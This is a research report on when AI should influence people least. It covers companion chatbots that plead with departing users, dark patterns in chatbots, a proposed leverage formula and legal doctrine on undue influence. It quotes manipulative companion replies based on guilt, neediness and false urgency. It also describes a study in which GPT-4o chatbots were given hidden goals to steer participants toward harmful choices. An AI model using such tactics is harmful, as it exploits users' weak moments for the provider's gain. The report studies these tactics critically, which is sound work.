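# Identifying the moments when AI should influence people least

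## The proposal and the terms it uses

AI companion apps such as Replika, Chai and Character.ai offer chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant. Some users treat a chat much like a conversation with a person and say goodbye before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) opens with an example in which the user writes, "It's time for me to head out", and the companion answers, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." A Harvard Gazette article on the same research, *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), takes its headline from a blunter reply, which continued, "Please don't leave, I need you!"

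The user in these exchanges has already decided to leave. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that a goodbye is a voluntary signal, and that a company that earns its money from engagement will be tempted to use it to delay the user's exit. Similar opportunities arise when a user hesitates over a purchase, asks how to cancel a subscription, or writes in despair in the middle of the night. In this report, a high-leverage moment is a point in an interaction where a small push from the AI can change a choice that matters to the user and is hard to undo. Signing a loan agreement easily qualifies. A single goodbye barely does, because losing half an hour to a chatbot is no great harm and the user can always try again to leave.

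The proposal is that AI systems should influence people least at these moments. It has three steps, and each raises a separate question.

The first step is to list the kinds of situation in which a reply can influence the user unusually strongly and the outcome matters a lot. It is not obvious which situations belong on the list, or whether this leverage can be measured or is just a label for situations that feel delicate.

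Next, the system has to recognise a moment when it arrives. The detector is whatever does this, either the model itself or a separate classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories). De Freitas and colleagues describe the farewell as a natural and detectable cue, and it is probably about the easiest moment to detect. Someone deciding whether to lend money to a new acquaintance may never mention that they are close to a decision. So the question is how reliable a detector could be and what harm its mistakes would do.

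Finally, the model follows a stricter rule, the non-influence norm, which forbids or limits some kinds of influence during a high-leverage moment. Deciding which kinds is difficult. Under a rule against all influence, a model would stay neutral while a user described taking an overdose, and the user could die.

The proposal is a research question, not an established method, and some parts of it have evidence while others have very little. The case for singling out moments is mostly practical. Nearly everything a chatbot writes influences the reader a little, and users want much of that influence, so a general ban would be unworkable. A rule confined to a few moments could be strict and still leave ordinary conversation alone. However, it would also encourage displacement, in which the pressure on the user moves to an earlier moment that the rule doesn't cover.

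### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence, the broadest of the terms, covers anything the AI does that changes what a person believes or does. In a chat, this can be as slight as naming one hotel before another. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, made an early attempt to define the terms for generative AI in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through threats or incentives that a person cannot resist, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that a person can resist, at least in theory, and it includes both rational persuasion and manipulation.

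On their definition, a chatbot's output is rational persuasion if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving the user relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. One of their examples is a system that gives someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work. Manipulative output is just as likely to change the user's mind, but by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. "I need you" fits the second definition well because it relies on guilt and the false suggestion that someone will suffer, and has no bearing on whether the user ought to go to bed.

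In this report, manipulation means influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgement instead of giving reasons. The influence doesn't have to be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. On a strict reading, that might exclude an AI companion's plea for a user to stay, because the user can see what the plea is for (though they may not understand that it also earns the company money). El-Sayed and colleagues can count the plea as manipulation because they include influence that counters reason, which stirs up feelings that the person is aware of but that pull against their considered judgement. They distinguish this from influence that bypasses reason by working outside a person's awareness, a distinction they borrow from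 the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby.

The other detail is whether manipulation requires intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2024 framework and describes manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. "Deliberately" is an awkward word to apply to a language model, because people disagree about whether such a system intends anything. The 2024 definition of manipulative outputs avoids this problem. It depends only on how a text works and its likely effect on the reader, so a detector or an outside tester can use it.

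El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between manipulation and honest argument is hard to sustain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. A chatbot can do both in one message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the distinction contentious, and a rule that depended entirely on it would be open to the same dispute.

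Such a rule would also miss some of the harm. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy even if nothing else goes wrong, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then does. On their account, rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. They imagine someone who follows good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal, not knowing the child is allergic to an ingredient. Honest reasons offered to someone about to do something irreversible carry a similar risk, so a non-influence norm may need to restrict more than manipulation.

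### How dark patterns change in a chat

A dark pattern is a design or wording that steers users into choices that benefit the provider and that the users would not otherwise make. The term was first applied to websites, where standard examples include pre-ticked boxes and countdown timers on offers. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) reviewed existing catalogues of dark patterns to see which could apply to chatbots. One of their examples comes from a complaint against Replika. The app sent a user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user tried to open them, the chatbot replied, "No worries! Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together."

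On a web page, a dark pattern is usually in the layout. A designer decided where the button goes, which option is the default and which has the brighter colour. In a chat, the dark pattern can be in the sentences themselves, and Joshi and colleagues point out that no person need have written them. Training data, fine-tuning, the developer's standing instructions and the user's own messages all shape what the model produces, so it can write something manipulative without any designer having meant to deceive. The researchers do not think this excuses the companies. Platforms differ in which patterns they show, which suggests design choices matter, and developers can tune a model to favour engagement.

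Generated text also adapts to the user. *AI Watchdog* (2026) contrasts the fixed tricks of web pages with manipulation that a model generates in real time and tailors to the individual. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that expresses disappointment when the user resists a suggestion and can adjust its appeals over several turns. An auditor can find a pre-ticked box by visiting the checkout page, but a chatbot's plea to stay appears only after the user says goodbye. This is a good reason for the proposal to focus on moments rather than screens.

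The taxonomy of Joshi and colleagues already includes patterns that depend on timing. "Safety Blackmail" is a request for extra personal data when the user is under pressure, as when a website asks for a second email address just after a password reset. For a chat version, they asked ChatGPT to help make sense of lab results. It offered to interpret the actual report if the user shared the details, and advised leaving out names and ID numbers. This example is open to doubt, since many people with a worrying blood test would want that offer, and the message alone does not show whether it is help or data collection. "Targeting Users when Vulnerable" is the pattern closest to the subject of this report. It covers exploiting emotional vulnerability for the platform's benefit, for instance by showing advertisements when someone is susceptible. Joshi and colleagues said they had no evidence of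 companies using this tactic in chatbots, but they listed it because a system optimised for engagement could arrive at it anyway.

### Calo and the buyer's weak moment

The idea that sellers might look for such moments is older than chatbots. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) starts from a marketing study that purported to show that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings, and that advised companies to concentrate on these "prime vulnerability moments" to sell beauty products. Calo, a law professor, then imagines a person trying not to snack between meals who gets a text from the nearest donut shop exactly when they are least likely to resist.

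The article extends work from 1999 by Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who used the term "market manipulation" for the way companies profit from known flaws in how people think. The usual example is a price of $9.99, which works on everyone at once. Calo argued that digital commerce lets companies do the same thing to one person at a time. When people shop through devices and sites that someone else designed, companies can record what each customer does, control every aspect of the encounter, and choose when to approach them.

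In the method Calo described, a firm models what a rational customer would do in some situation, then searches millions of transactions for cases where customers departed from the model and identifies the factors that accompanied those departures. It then watches for the same factors to occur together again and targets the customer when they do. If people turned out to pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, for example, the firm could profit without knowing why. Calo admitted that modelling rational choice would probably prove infeasible, because what is rational for a young investor may not be for an old one, and suggested that firms could look for departures from typical behaviour instead. Calo also admitted to some speculation, but pointed to early signs such as a patent application for advertising based on behavioural economics and a trade in "sucker lists" of vulnerable consumers.

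Calo answered the obvious objection that good salespeople have always read their customers. A salesperson can read a customer but cannot rebuild the shop around that customer, Calo replied, while online advertising reached millions of people with messages made for groups. Combining the salesperson's attention to the individual with advertising's reach would be new, and Calo called this the "systemization of the personal". The phrase describes companion apps well, because each app holds a separate, adaptive conversation with each of its users.

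The proposal reverses the method Calo describes. Someone still has to learn which signs mark a weak moment, and a system still has to watch for them, but the model holds back where Calo's firm would take advantage. A rough precedent in consumer law is the cooling-off period that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on door-to-door sales in 1972. Calo explains that a buyer on the doorstep has had no chance to adopt a critical frame of mind and cannot easily get away without being rude. It is similarly hard to say goodnight to a pleading companion. The rule is based on the situation, so it applies to honest and dishonest salespeople alike.

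A less scrupulous operator could use a detector designed to identify when a model should hold back to decide when to apply pressure instead. Restraint also requires more information than exploitation does. Calo's firm needed only a correlation with profit, but a model that must hold back and still speak up when someone is in danger needs some information about whose interests a reply would serve.

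### Who benefits

Calo resolves most of that last problem by proposing that regulators and courts intervene only where the incentives of firm and consumer clearly diverge. A hospital that searches patient records for dangerous combinations of drugs uses much the same techniques as a manipulative seller, but its patients want it to succeed. When a florist charges a customer more after learning that she has just had a fight with her spouse, their incentives clearly diverge, because the customer would rather pay less.

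The proposal distinguishes two kinds of chatbot influence. Provider-serving influence benefits the company, a sponsor or the system itself, and not the user, as when a chatbot pleads with the user to stay. Protective influence aims to keep the user from serious harm, as when a chatbot urges someone in danger to call for help. The proposal targets provider-serving influence and would fail badly if it also suppressed protective influence.

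This distinction is separate from the one between manipulation and rational persuasion, though the two are easily confused. A chatbot that accurately tells a departing subscriber what they will lose is using rational persuasion on the provider's behalf. One that exaggerates a danger to frighten a user into seeing a doctor is manipulating them for their own protection. The first is honest and the second is well meant, but that does not settle whether a stricter rule should allow either.

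Some influence is neither provider-serving nor protective. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly sign up for persuasion when they want coaching, help with their weight or a new skill. A student who has asked a chatbot to keep them working on their thesis until midnight may be annoyed if it lets them stop at half past ten without comment, even though no serious harm is expected. Other cases are mixed. Calo conceded that people disagree about whether an advertisement matched to someone's interests serves the customer or the firm. The overlap can be more awkward with a companion app. If a distressed and lonely user says goodnight and the chatbot asks them to stay and talk, the request may protect the user, but it also lengthens the session from which the company earns its money.

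## What makes a moment high-leverage

When a lonely user says goodnight, whether an AI should be especially restrained depends partly on three things: how far its reply could shift what the user does (pliability), how much the outcome matters (stakes), and whether the user could put it right the next day (reversibility). One way to make leverage precise enough to argue about is to give each a number and multiply them.

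### A rough formula

Pliability is how far what the AI says can shift the user's choice at a given moment, compared with a neutral reply. Suppose that a user who gets a plain "Goodnight, sleep well" closes the app nine times in ten. If the most effective message the model could send would cut that to six in ten, the pliability of the moment is 0.3. In symbols, with m standing for any message the model could send:

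pliability = the largest value, over all m, of | P(choice after m) − P(choice after a neutral reply) |

Taking the largest value means that pliability depends on the moment, not on how the chatbot usually behaves. A goodbye is just as pliable even if the chatbot never pleads with the user to stay. Pliability does depend on which messages count as available, since a model that is free to lie can usually shift people further. The neutral reply is also hard to define, because even "Goodnight" slightly encourages the user to go.

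Stakes are how much better or worse off the user is depending on which way the choice goes, before any attempt at repair. Reversibility is how fully and cheaply the user can undo the choice later, and the formula needs its opposite, the share of the loss that the user cannot recover:

leverage = pliability × stakes × share of the loss that cannot be undone

This formula is a simplification to make the reasoning easier to follow, and it assumes that the factors multiply. The first multiplication is fairly natural, because a change in probability times a difference in outcome gives the average loss over many such users. The second reduces that loss by whatever they can get back. The formula gives sensible results at the extremes, where leverage falls to zero if no message would make a difference, if nothing depends on the choice, or if the user can undo everything without losing anything. It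 is cruder in between. For example, it counts someone who recovers all their money after six months of worry as having lost nothing, unless the stakes include the worry. It also pairs the most effective message with the full stakes, although that message may push the user towards something fairly harmless.

The table below uses invented numbers. One point of stakes is roughly as bad as wasting a dollar.

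| Moment | Pliability | Stakes | Share that cannot be undone | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a $20 gadget with a refund | 0.6 | 20 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| One goodbye that costs half an hour's sleep | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The same goodbye every night for a year | 0.3 each night | 5 each night | 1 | about 548 in total |
| A suicidal crisis | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 20,000 |

The shopper is the easiest to sway and has the least to lose. The person in crisis is one-thirtieth as easy to sway, but that moment has more than 16,000 times the leverage of the shopper's. The value assigned to a life is arbitrary, but any value that isn't absurdly low gives the same ranking. A detector that looked only for users who are easy to sway would protect the shopper from buying a gadget but miss the person in crisis.

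The goodbye is awkward in a different way. A user can always try again to leave but can't get the sleep back, so the whole loss is permanent. Each night it is still trivial, and a rule that applied only above some threshold would never apply to it, even though the year's total is hundreds of times the leverage of the purchase. (The total assumes that every night costs the same. In practice the user might learn to ignore the pleas, or come to depend on them.)

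Leverage also measures the size of a possible effect, whether good or bad. A high figure for the crisis means that a careless reply could do terrible damage and a good one could save a life. The formula can identify the moments that need a special rule, but it cannot determine whether that rule should require silence.

### Important moments in Pac-Man

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, already had a measure of how much a moment matters. In *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), a trained program taught a beginner to play Pac-Man. The teacher could recommend only a fixed number of moves, so it had to choose when to give advice.

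Such a program keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total reward it will earn if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state is important if one move wins a lot of points and another runs into a ghost, and unimportant if every move leads to about the same score. Torrey and Taylor took this measure from Clouse, who had used it to estimate how confident a learner was.

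The Pac-Man teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. When teacher and student were the same kind of program, saving the advice for important states worked slightly but consistently better than giving it all at the start. It worked better still if the teacher also waited until the student was about to make a mistake. That required the student to announce its moves in advance, so Torrey and Taylor also tried a teacher that learned to predict them. The predicting teacher usually did better than one that went by importance alone when its predictions were right around 80% of the time, but it did slightly worse in one pairing where they were right only 61% of the time.

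State importance covers both stakes and reversibility. A Q-value includes everything that happens after an action, so a wrong turn that Pac-Man can easily reverse loses few points. Stakes in the leverage formula therefore have to mean the loss before repair, or the formula would count reversibility twice. The check for mistakes corresponds to pliability, because advice to do what the student was already going to do changes nothing.

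The measure does not work for people without that second part. A driver on an ordinary road could always swerve into the oncoming lane, so the gap between the best and worst action is enormous at almost every moment. But nothing a chatbot wrote would normally make the driver do it, so the leverage is close to zero. The other difference is that Pac-Man has a score. Nobody has a trained Q-function for a person's life, so someone has to judge the stakes.

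### Vulnerable and receptive

Health researchers have studied the timing of messages more directly. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a programme, usually on a phone, that aims to give the right kind and amount of support at the right time. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* sets out the main concepts from Nahum-Shani and colleagues. A state of vulnerability is a time when someone is susceptible to a bad health outcome, and a state of opportunity is a time when they are open to a good change. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* gives the example of an adult with social anxiety disorder who is in a public place and could use a prompt to approach people. Receptivity is whether the person is able and willing to take in and use the support.

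None of these concepts is quite the same as pliability. Vulnerability in this sense mostly concerns what could go wrong. Receptivity is closer, but it concerns help the person has signed up for. Someone can be unreceptive to a breathing exercise and still give in to a plea or an advertisement.

Vulnerability and receptivity do not always occur together. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which stressed people were less available for interruptions than happy and energetic people. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* suggests that a fixed cutoff for distress may have identified moments that participants did not see as a chance to seek support.

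*PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) used data from 50 cancer survivors to predict separately whether people wanted to change how they were feeling and whether they were available for support. Adding a current diary entry to the phone's sensor data raised the accuracy of predicting the desire to change from 0.651 to 0.743, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The accuracy of predicting availability rose only from 0.713 to 0.722. A system that detects distress well may therefore be no better at detecting who is ready to act on a message.

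Some evidence suggests that timing itself matters. Mishra and colleagues gave 83 people a chatbot that encouraged them to walk more, and receptivity was up to 40% higher when a model chose the moment than when messages went out at random. However, receptivity measures how people responded to the messages, not whether the messages changed their decisions.

*Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* describes a chatbot for older adults with cognitive decline. It suggests an activity, such as a half-hour walk, only after the person has confirmed both a need and a willingness to act that day. The proposal would reverse this rule for provider-serving influence, so that a model should avoid such influence when a user is both at risk and open to suggestion.

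### What counts as undue influence

Judges have dealt for much longer with people who take advantage of others at vulnerable moments. In June 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a California elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, and he signed a letter of resignation the next day. According to his later complaint, the superintendent and the principal came to his apartment when he had not slept for 40 hours. They said that they wanted to help, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that if he didn't resign at once, the district would fire him and publicise the arrest. The charges were dismissed in July, but the district would not take him back.

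On appeal, Fleming (1966), in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, found no adequate claim of duress, fraud or mistake, but let the claim of undue influence proceed. The court decided only whether the complaint stated a case, not whether it was true. Undue influence in this sense combines undue susceptibility in one person with excessive pressure from another, and doesn't require anyone to have lied. The susceptibility "need not be long-lasting nor wholly incapacitating" and can come from age, physical condition or emotional anguish.

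Fleming listed seven signs of excessive pressure, several of which usually appear together. The discussion happens at an unusual time, or the deal closes in an unusual place. The persuaders insist on finishing at once and dwell on the dangers of delay. Several persuaders press one person, who has no adviser and is told there is no time to find one. In one case Fleming cited, four of a dead man's relatives persuaded his pregnant widow to sign away her share of the estate a day or two after the funeral. In another, a broker and four companions woke a landowner at one in the morning to get a signature.

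Pliability combines the person's condition with the pressure on them, because it measures only how far the most effective message could shift the choice. Fleming's version is more useful for writing a rule because it separates what the persuader controls from circumstances that already exist. A chatbot user is often alone at one in the morning, with no adviser. The model didn't cause this, but it does control whether it hurries the user or discourages a second opinion.

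Fleming also described what fair persuasion would have looked like. A day or two after Odorizzi's release on bail, the superintendent could have called him into the office during business hours, explained the choice, and given him time to see a lawyer and decide overnight. The request and the stakes would have been much the same, but Odorizzi would have been better able to resist pressure. The doctrine doesn't protect people from every decision they regret. Someone who buys a dress on impulse, or desert land in the hope that it will become the next Palm Springs, is still bound by the purchase.

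The legal remedy for undue influence is to cancel the transaction, which reverses the choice. This doesn't help when a court cannot undo the choice, and a rule that applies beforehand would matter most in those cases.

### How far a chatbot can shift a choice

The evidence that exhaustion and distress make people easier to sway is less direct than one might expect. Researchers on decision-making distinguish "hot" states, such as anger, fear, craving or pain, from calm, "cold" ones. The best-known idea in this work is the economist George Loewenstein's hot-cold empathy gap, which is that people in one state misjudge what they would want in the other. This is a good reason to be wary of a large decision made in a hot state, but it doesn't show that people in hot states are easier to influence. A furious person, for example, may choose very differently from a calm one and still ignore everything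 anyone tells them.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came close to measuring pliability itself, though not in hot states. They randomly assigned 233 adults to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three chatbots, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral chatbot was told to help the user. The manipulative one had a hidden goal of steering the participant toward a harmful option. It earned 100 points if the participant chose one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same goal and a list of eleven known tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

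Each participant worked through three hypothetical scenarios, each with four options, one good and three harmful. In the financial scenarios they chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The harmful options included a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist and a subscription whose fees would eventually exceed the budget. The emotional scenarios were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work, and the harmful options included self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

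In the financial scenarios, participants shifted to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral chatbot, 61.4% with the manipulative one and 59.6% with the one that also had a list of tactics. (The paper's abstract gives the first two figures as 35.8% and 62.3%.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. A hidden goal alone raised these rates, and adding the list of tactics did not raise them further.

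In Sabour and colleagues' study, people were about equally pliable in financial and emotional decisions, on the definition of pliability used here. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the manipulative one added about 33 percentage points in the financial scenarios and just under 30 in the emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible about money, perhaps because they trust an AI's apparent objectivity too much, but most of the gap between the two kinds of decision was already there with the neutral chatbot.

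These are rough estimates. Pliability depends on the most effective message available, and the researchers tried only two manipulative designs, so the true maximum could be higher. On the other hand, no participant stood to lose anything, and a "shift" could be a move from one harmful option to another. The experiment also rightly excluded people with a physical or mental illness and avoided traumatic subjects, so it provides little evidence about people in distress. Finally, it compared different chatbots in the same situations. The case for singling out moments requires comparing the same chatbot at different moments, which trials that randomise timing can do.

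The experiment bears on reversibility because people who don't notice an attempt to influence them may see no reason to ask for a refund, even if they have a right to one. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten participants with a manipulative chatbot mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% did, or 28.9% when the chatbot had the list of tactics.

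### Situations or groups

The same experiment gives a little evidence against the idea that some people are always easier to sway. If they were, it might be simpler to protect them all the time than to identify high-leverage moments. Age, sex, education and marital status did not significantly predict who shifted to a harmful option, while the choice of chatbot made a large difference. Lower self-esteem did predict harmful shifts in the financial scenarios. But the participants were healthy adults with an average age of about 31, so the groups that protective rules usually cover were mostly missing.

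In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that when chatbots speak in a caring, human way, a "vulnerability situation" should trigger protection. This is a combination of circumstances that makes a particular kind of empathic reply likely to do serious harm. It has four elements: the user's condition, including their mood, health and history with the system; the topic of the conversation; the relationship that is forming, for instance whether the chatbot is replacing other people; and the product and the company behind it, including memory, constant availability and incentives to keep users engaged.

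They describe five such situations, which can overlap:

- In a physical situation, the user's safety or health is at risk, and soothing replies may delay a call for help.
- In an emotional situation, the user has trouble regulating their feelings, so small errors of tone have large effects.
- In a cognitive situation, the chatbot may confirm a false belief by agreeing with it.
- In an autonomy situation, someone else's pressure or the user's reliance on the chatbot threatens to take over the user's decisions.
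- In a relational situation, attachment to the chatbot crowds out other relationships.

A vulnerability situation can last for months, whereas a high-leverage moment is a single point. Acute physical danger is usually both, but attachment is not, because it forms over many turns and, as Xu and colleagues write, "no single exchange is identifiable as the moment of harm." The nightly goodbye is an example, and such cases limit any rule based only on single moments.

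Xu and colleagues reject uniform rules, such as removing warm language for everyone. Companion chatbots have helped isolated users, and in some documented cases eased suicidal thoughts in students. Restricted users may also move to less regulated systems. Removing warm language may not prevent harm either, because "That sounds difficult; here are some options" can do the same harm as "I understand, and I am here" if either is available without limit.

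Xu and colleagues argue against rules for groups because a list of vulnerable groups is never complete and its categories overlap. They ask which group's rule should apply to a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Vulnerability also changes, so a person who was fine in January may not be in March, after a divorce or a diagnosis. They draw on the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who argued that people are vulnerable in some respect and under certain conditions, and that a permanent label misdescribes them. A label can also stigmatise people and become an excuse to overrule what they say they need. Xu and colleagues would let an assessment lapse when the situation ends, and would not have the system diagnose anyone.

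Xu and colleagues make an exception for minors. In their view, the main danger is that a child will learn a distorted idea of what a relationship is over thousands of ordinary conversations. A system can't detect this from any single message, so it has only the user's age to go on. Group membership should therefore raise the starting level of protection for everyone in the group, though it should not decide the response by itself. This seems right as an account of what systems should do, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems don't reliably meet their requirements.

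Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Of these three grounds, only the last concerns circumstances. Age and disability are the sort of lasting attributes that Xu and colleagues would treat only as a starting point. The requirement of significant harm resembles a threshold for stakes. A healthy, well-paid 40-year-old whose partner died last week would be highly vulnerable on Xu and colleagues' account, but might well fall outside all three grounds. A separate prohibition on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques applies to any user and could still protect that person. However, it depends on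 the technique and the harm, so it might not cover an honest, well-timed sales pitch the day after the funeral.

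## Leaving a conversation or a companion

Goodbyes are convenient to study because researchers can prompt them at any time and it is fairly clear what a neutral reply would look like. De Freitas and colleagues studied them by counting farewells in existing conversations, auditing six apps and running three experiments.

### How many users say goodbye

A rule about goodbyes would be of little use if people closed the app without saying one. To measure how often people say goodbye, the researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008; 11.5% of 20,810 on Flourish, a newer companion app for well-being; and 11.8% of 2,198 in an earlier study in which people talked to a GPT-4 companion every day for a week. The paper later gives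 the share as nearly a quarter of users, which fits only Cleverbot.

A rule that depended on a spoken farewell would therefore never apply in most conversations. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and the rate passed 50% among the most engaged users. De Freitas and colleagues take this as a sign that more involved users are more likely to say goodbye. That is plausible, and it would mean that the rule reaches heavy users best. But the search covered every message in a conversation, not just the last few, so it had more chances to find a match in longer ones, which may explain part of the pattern.

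### What six apps replied

For the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. It chatted with a companion for four exchanges and then sent a farewell chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", but they came from a simulated user talking to real apps.

Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. About a third of the manipulative replies used the most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that the companion would suffer if the user left, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. In 16%, the companion offered some benefit for staying, which the paper labels fear of missing out. In 13%, it wrote as if the user could not leave without its permission,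 and in 3% it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have combined tactics.

The share of manipulative replies varied widely between apps: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and zero on Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average of the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. The abstract of the first version gave 43%, and the closing discussion still has "nearly half", but the counts for the individual apps don't support either figure.

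The pleas appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship with the user. None appeared in Flourish, which suggests that a companion app can operate without them, though Flourish is a single app run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

It is less clear where the pleas come from. De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters written by its users. Some clingy replies may fit the character's personality. The researchers leave the cause open, but the influence serves the provider whether or not anyone planned it.

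### Why people stayed

The first experiment tested whether such replies work. Its 1,161 participants, with an average age of 42, talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them their required time was over and asked them to choose one of three farewells. Jessie responded with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit. Participants could leave by pressing a button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They earned a little extra for staying, but the researchers did not mention this beforehand.

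The table shows averages from this experiment. The last column comes from a separate experiment on the cost to the company.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
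| "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing had by far the largest effect, drawing about sixteen times as many messages as the neutral reply. (The abstract's "up to 14×" appears to be the increase over the neutral reply.) The effect amounted to an extra 82 seconds.

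It would be hard to object if participants had stayed because they were enjoying themselves, so the researchers asked how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped to explain the extra messages under all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending short, irritated answers. Enjoyment and guilt did not help to explain either. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the replies kept people talking, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could only ask about feelings afterwards.

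The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Much of the added engagement therefore came from people trying to say goodbye a second time. One participant offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another answered Jessie's plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

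The experiment has two important limits. First, participants did not decide to leave. A pop-up told them when to say goodbye, and they had no particular reason to go, whereas real users often do. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe a user who was worried about missing a nine o'clock curfew. The user's romantic AI companion replied, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt." Someone with a curfew may be harder to delay than a paid participant, or easier if they are fond of the companion.

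The other limit matters more for the proposal: as in Sabour and colleagues' study, nobody tested the same appeal at different moments, so "I want to say one more thing" might hold people's attention at any point in a conversation. For now, the better argument for singling out goodbyes is that the user has just said they want to leave, and a reply designed to keep them goes against that wish. Users rarely state their wishes so clearly in the middle of a chat.

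### Conversation length and the cost to the company

The promise of one more thing worked equally well after short and longer chats with the companion. In the second experiment, 1,160 Americans chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and then got either that promise or the neutral reply. The researchers conclude that this tactic needs very little rapport, which seems right, but 15 minutes is too short to form much of a relationship. They also tested only a tactic that works through curiosity, and they accept that guilt might have more force after longer or more intimate conversations.

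The third experiment tested whether manipulative farewells hurt the company, in which case it might drop them voluntarily. The researchers showed 1,137 Americans a short exchange from a fictional app and asked whether they would stop using it, warn others about it or hold the company legally liable. The neediest and most controlling replies made participants more likely to say they would do each of these.

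The promise of one more thing did not do significantly worse than the neutral reply on any of these measures, although participants rated it as more manipulative. A company that paid attention only to complaints and cancellations would therefore drop the crude tactics and keep the one that works best. The comparison slightly favors the tactic, because the neutral reply was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", and participants judged a few lines on a screen rather than experiencing the same tactic every night for months.

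### Ending a relationship

Leaving a companion for good is a bigger decision than closing an app for the night. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, nearly all aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in a diary. Some had used companion apps and others general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude.

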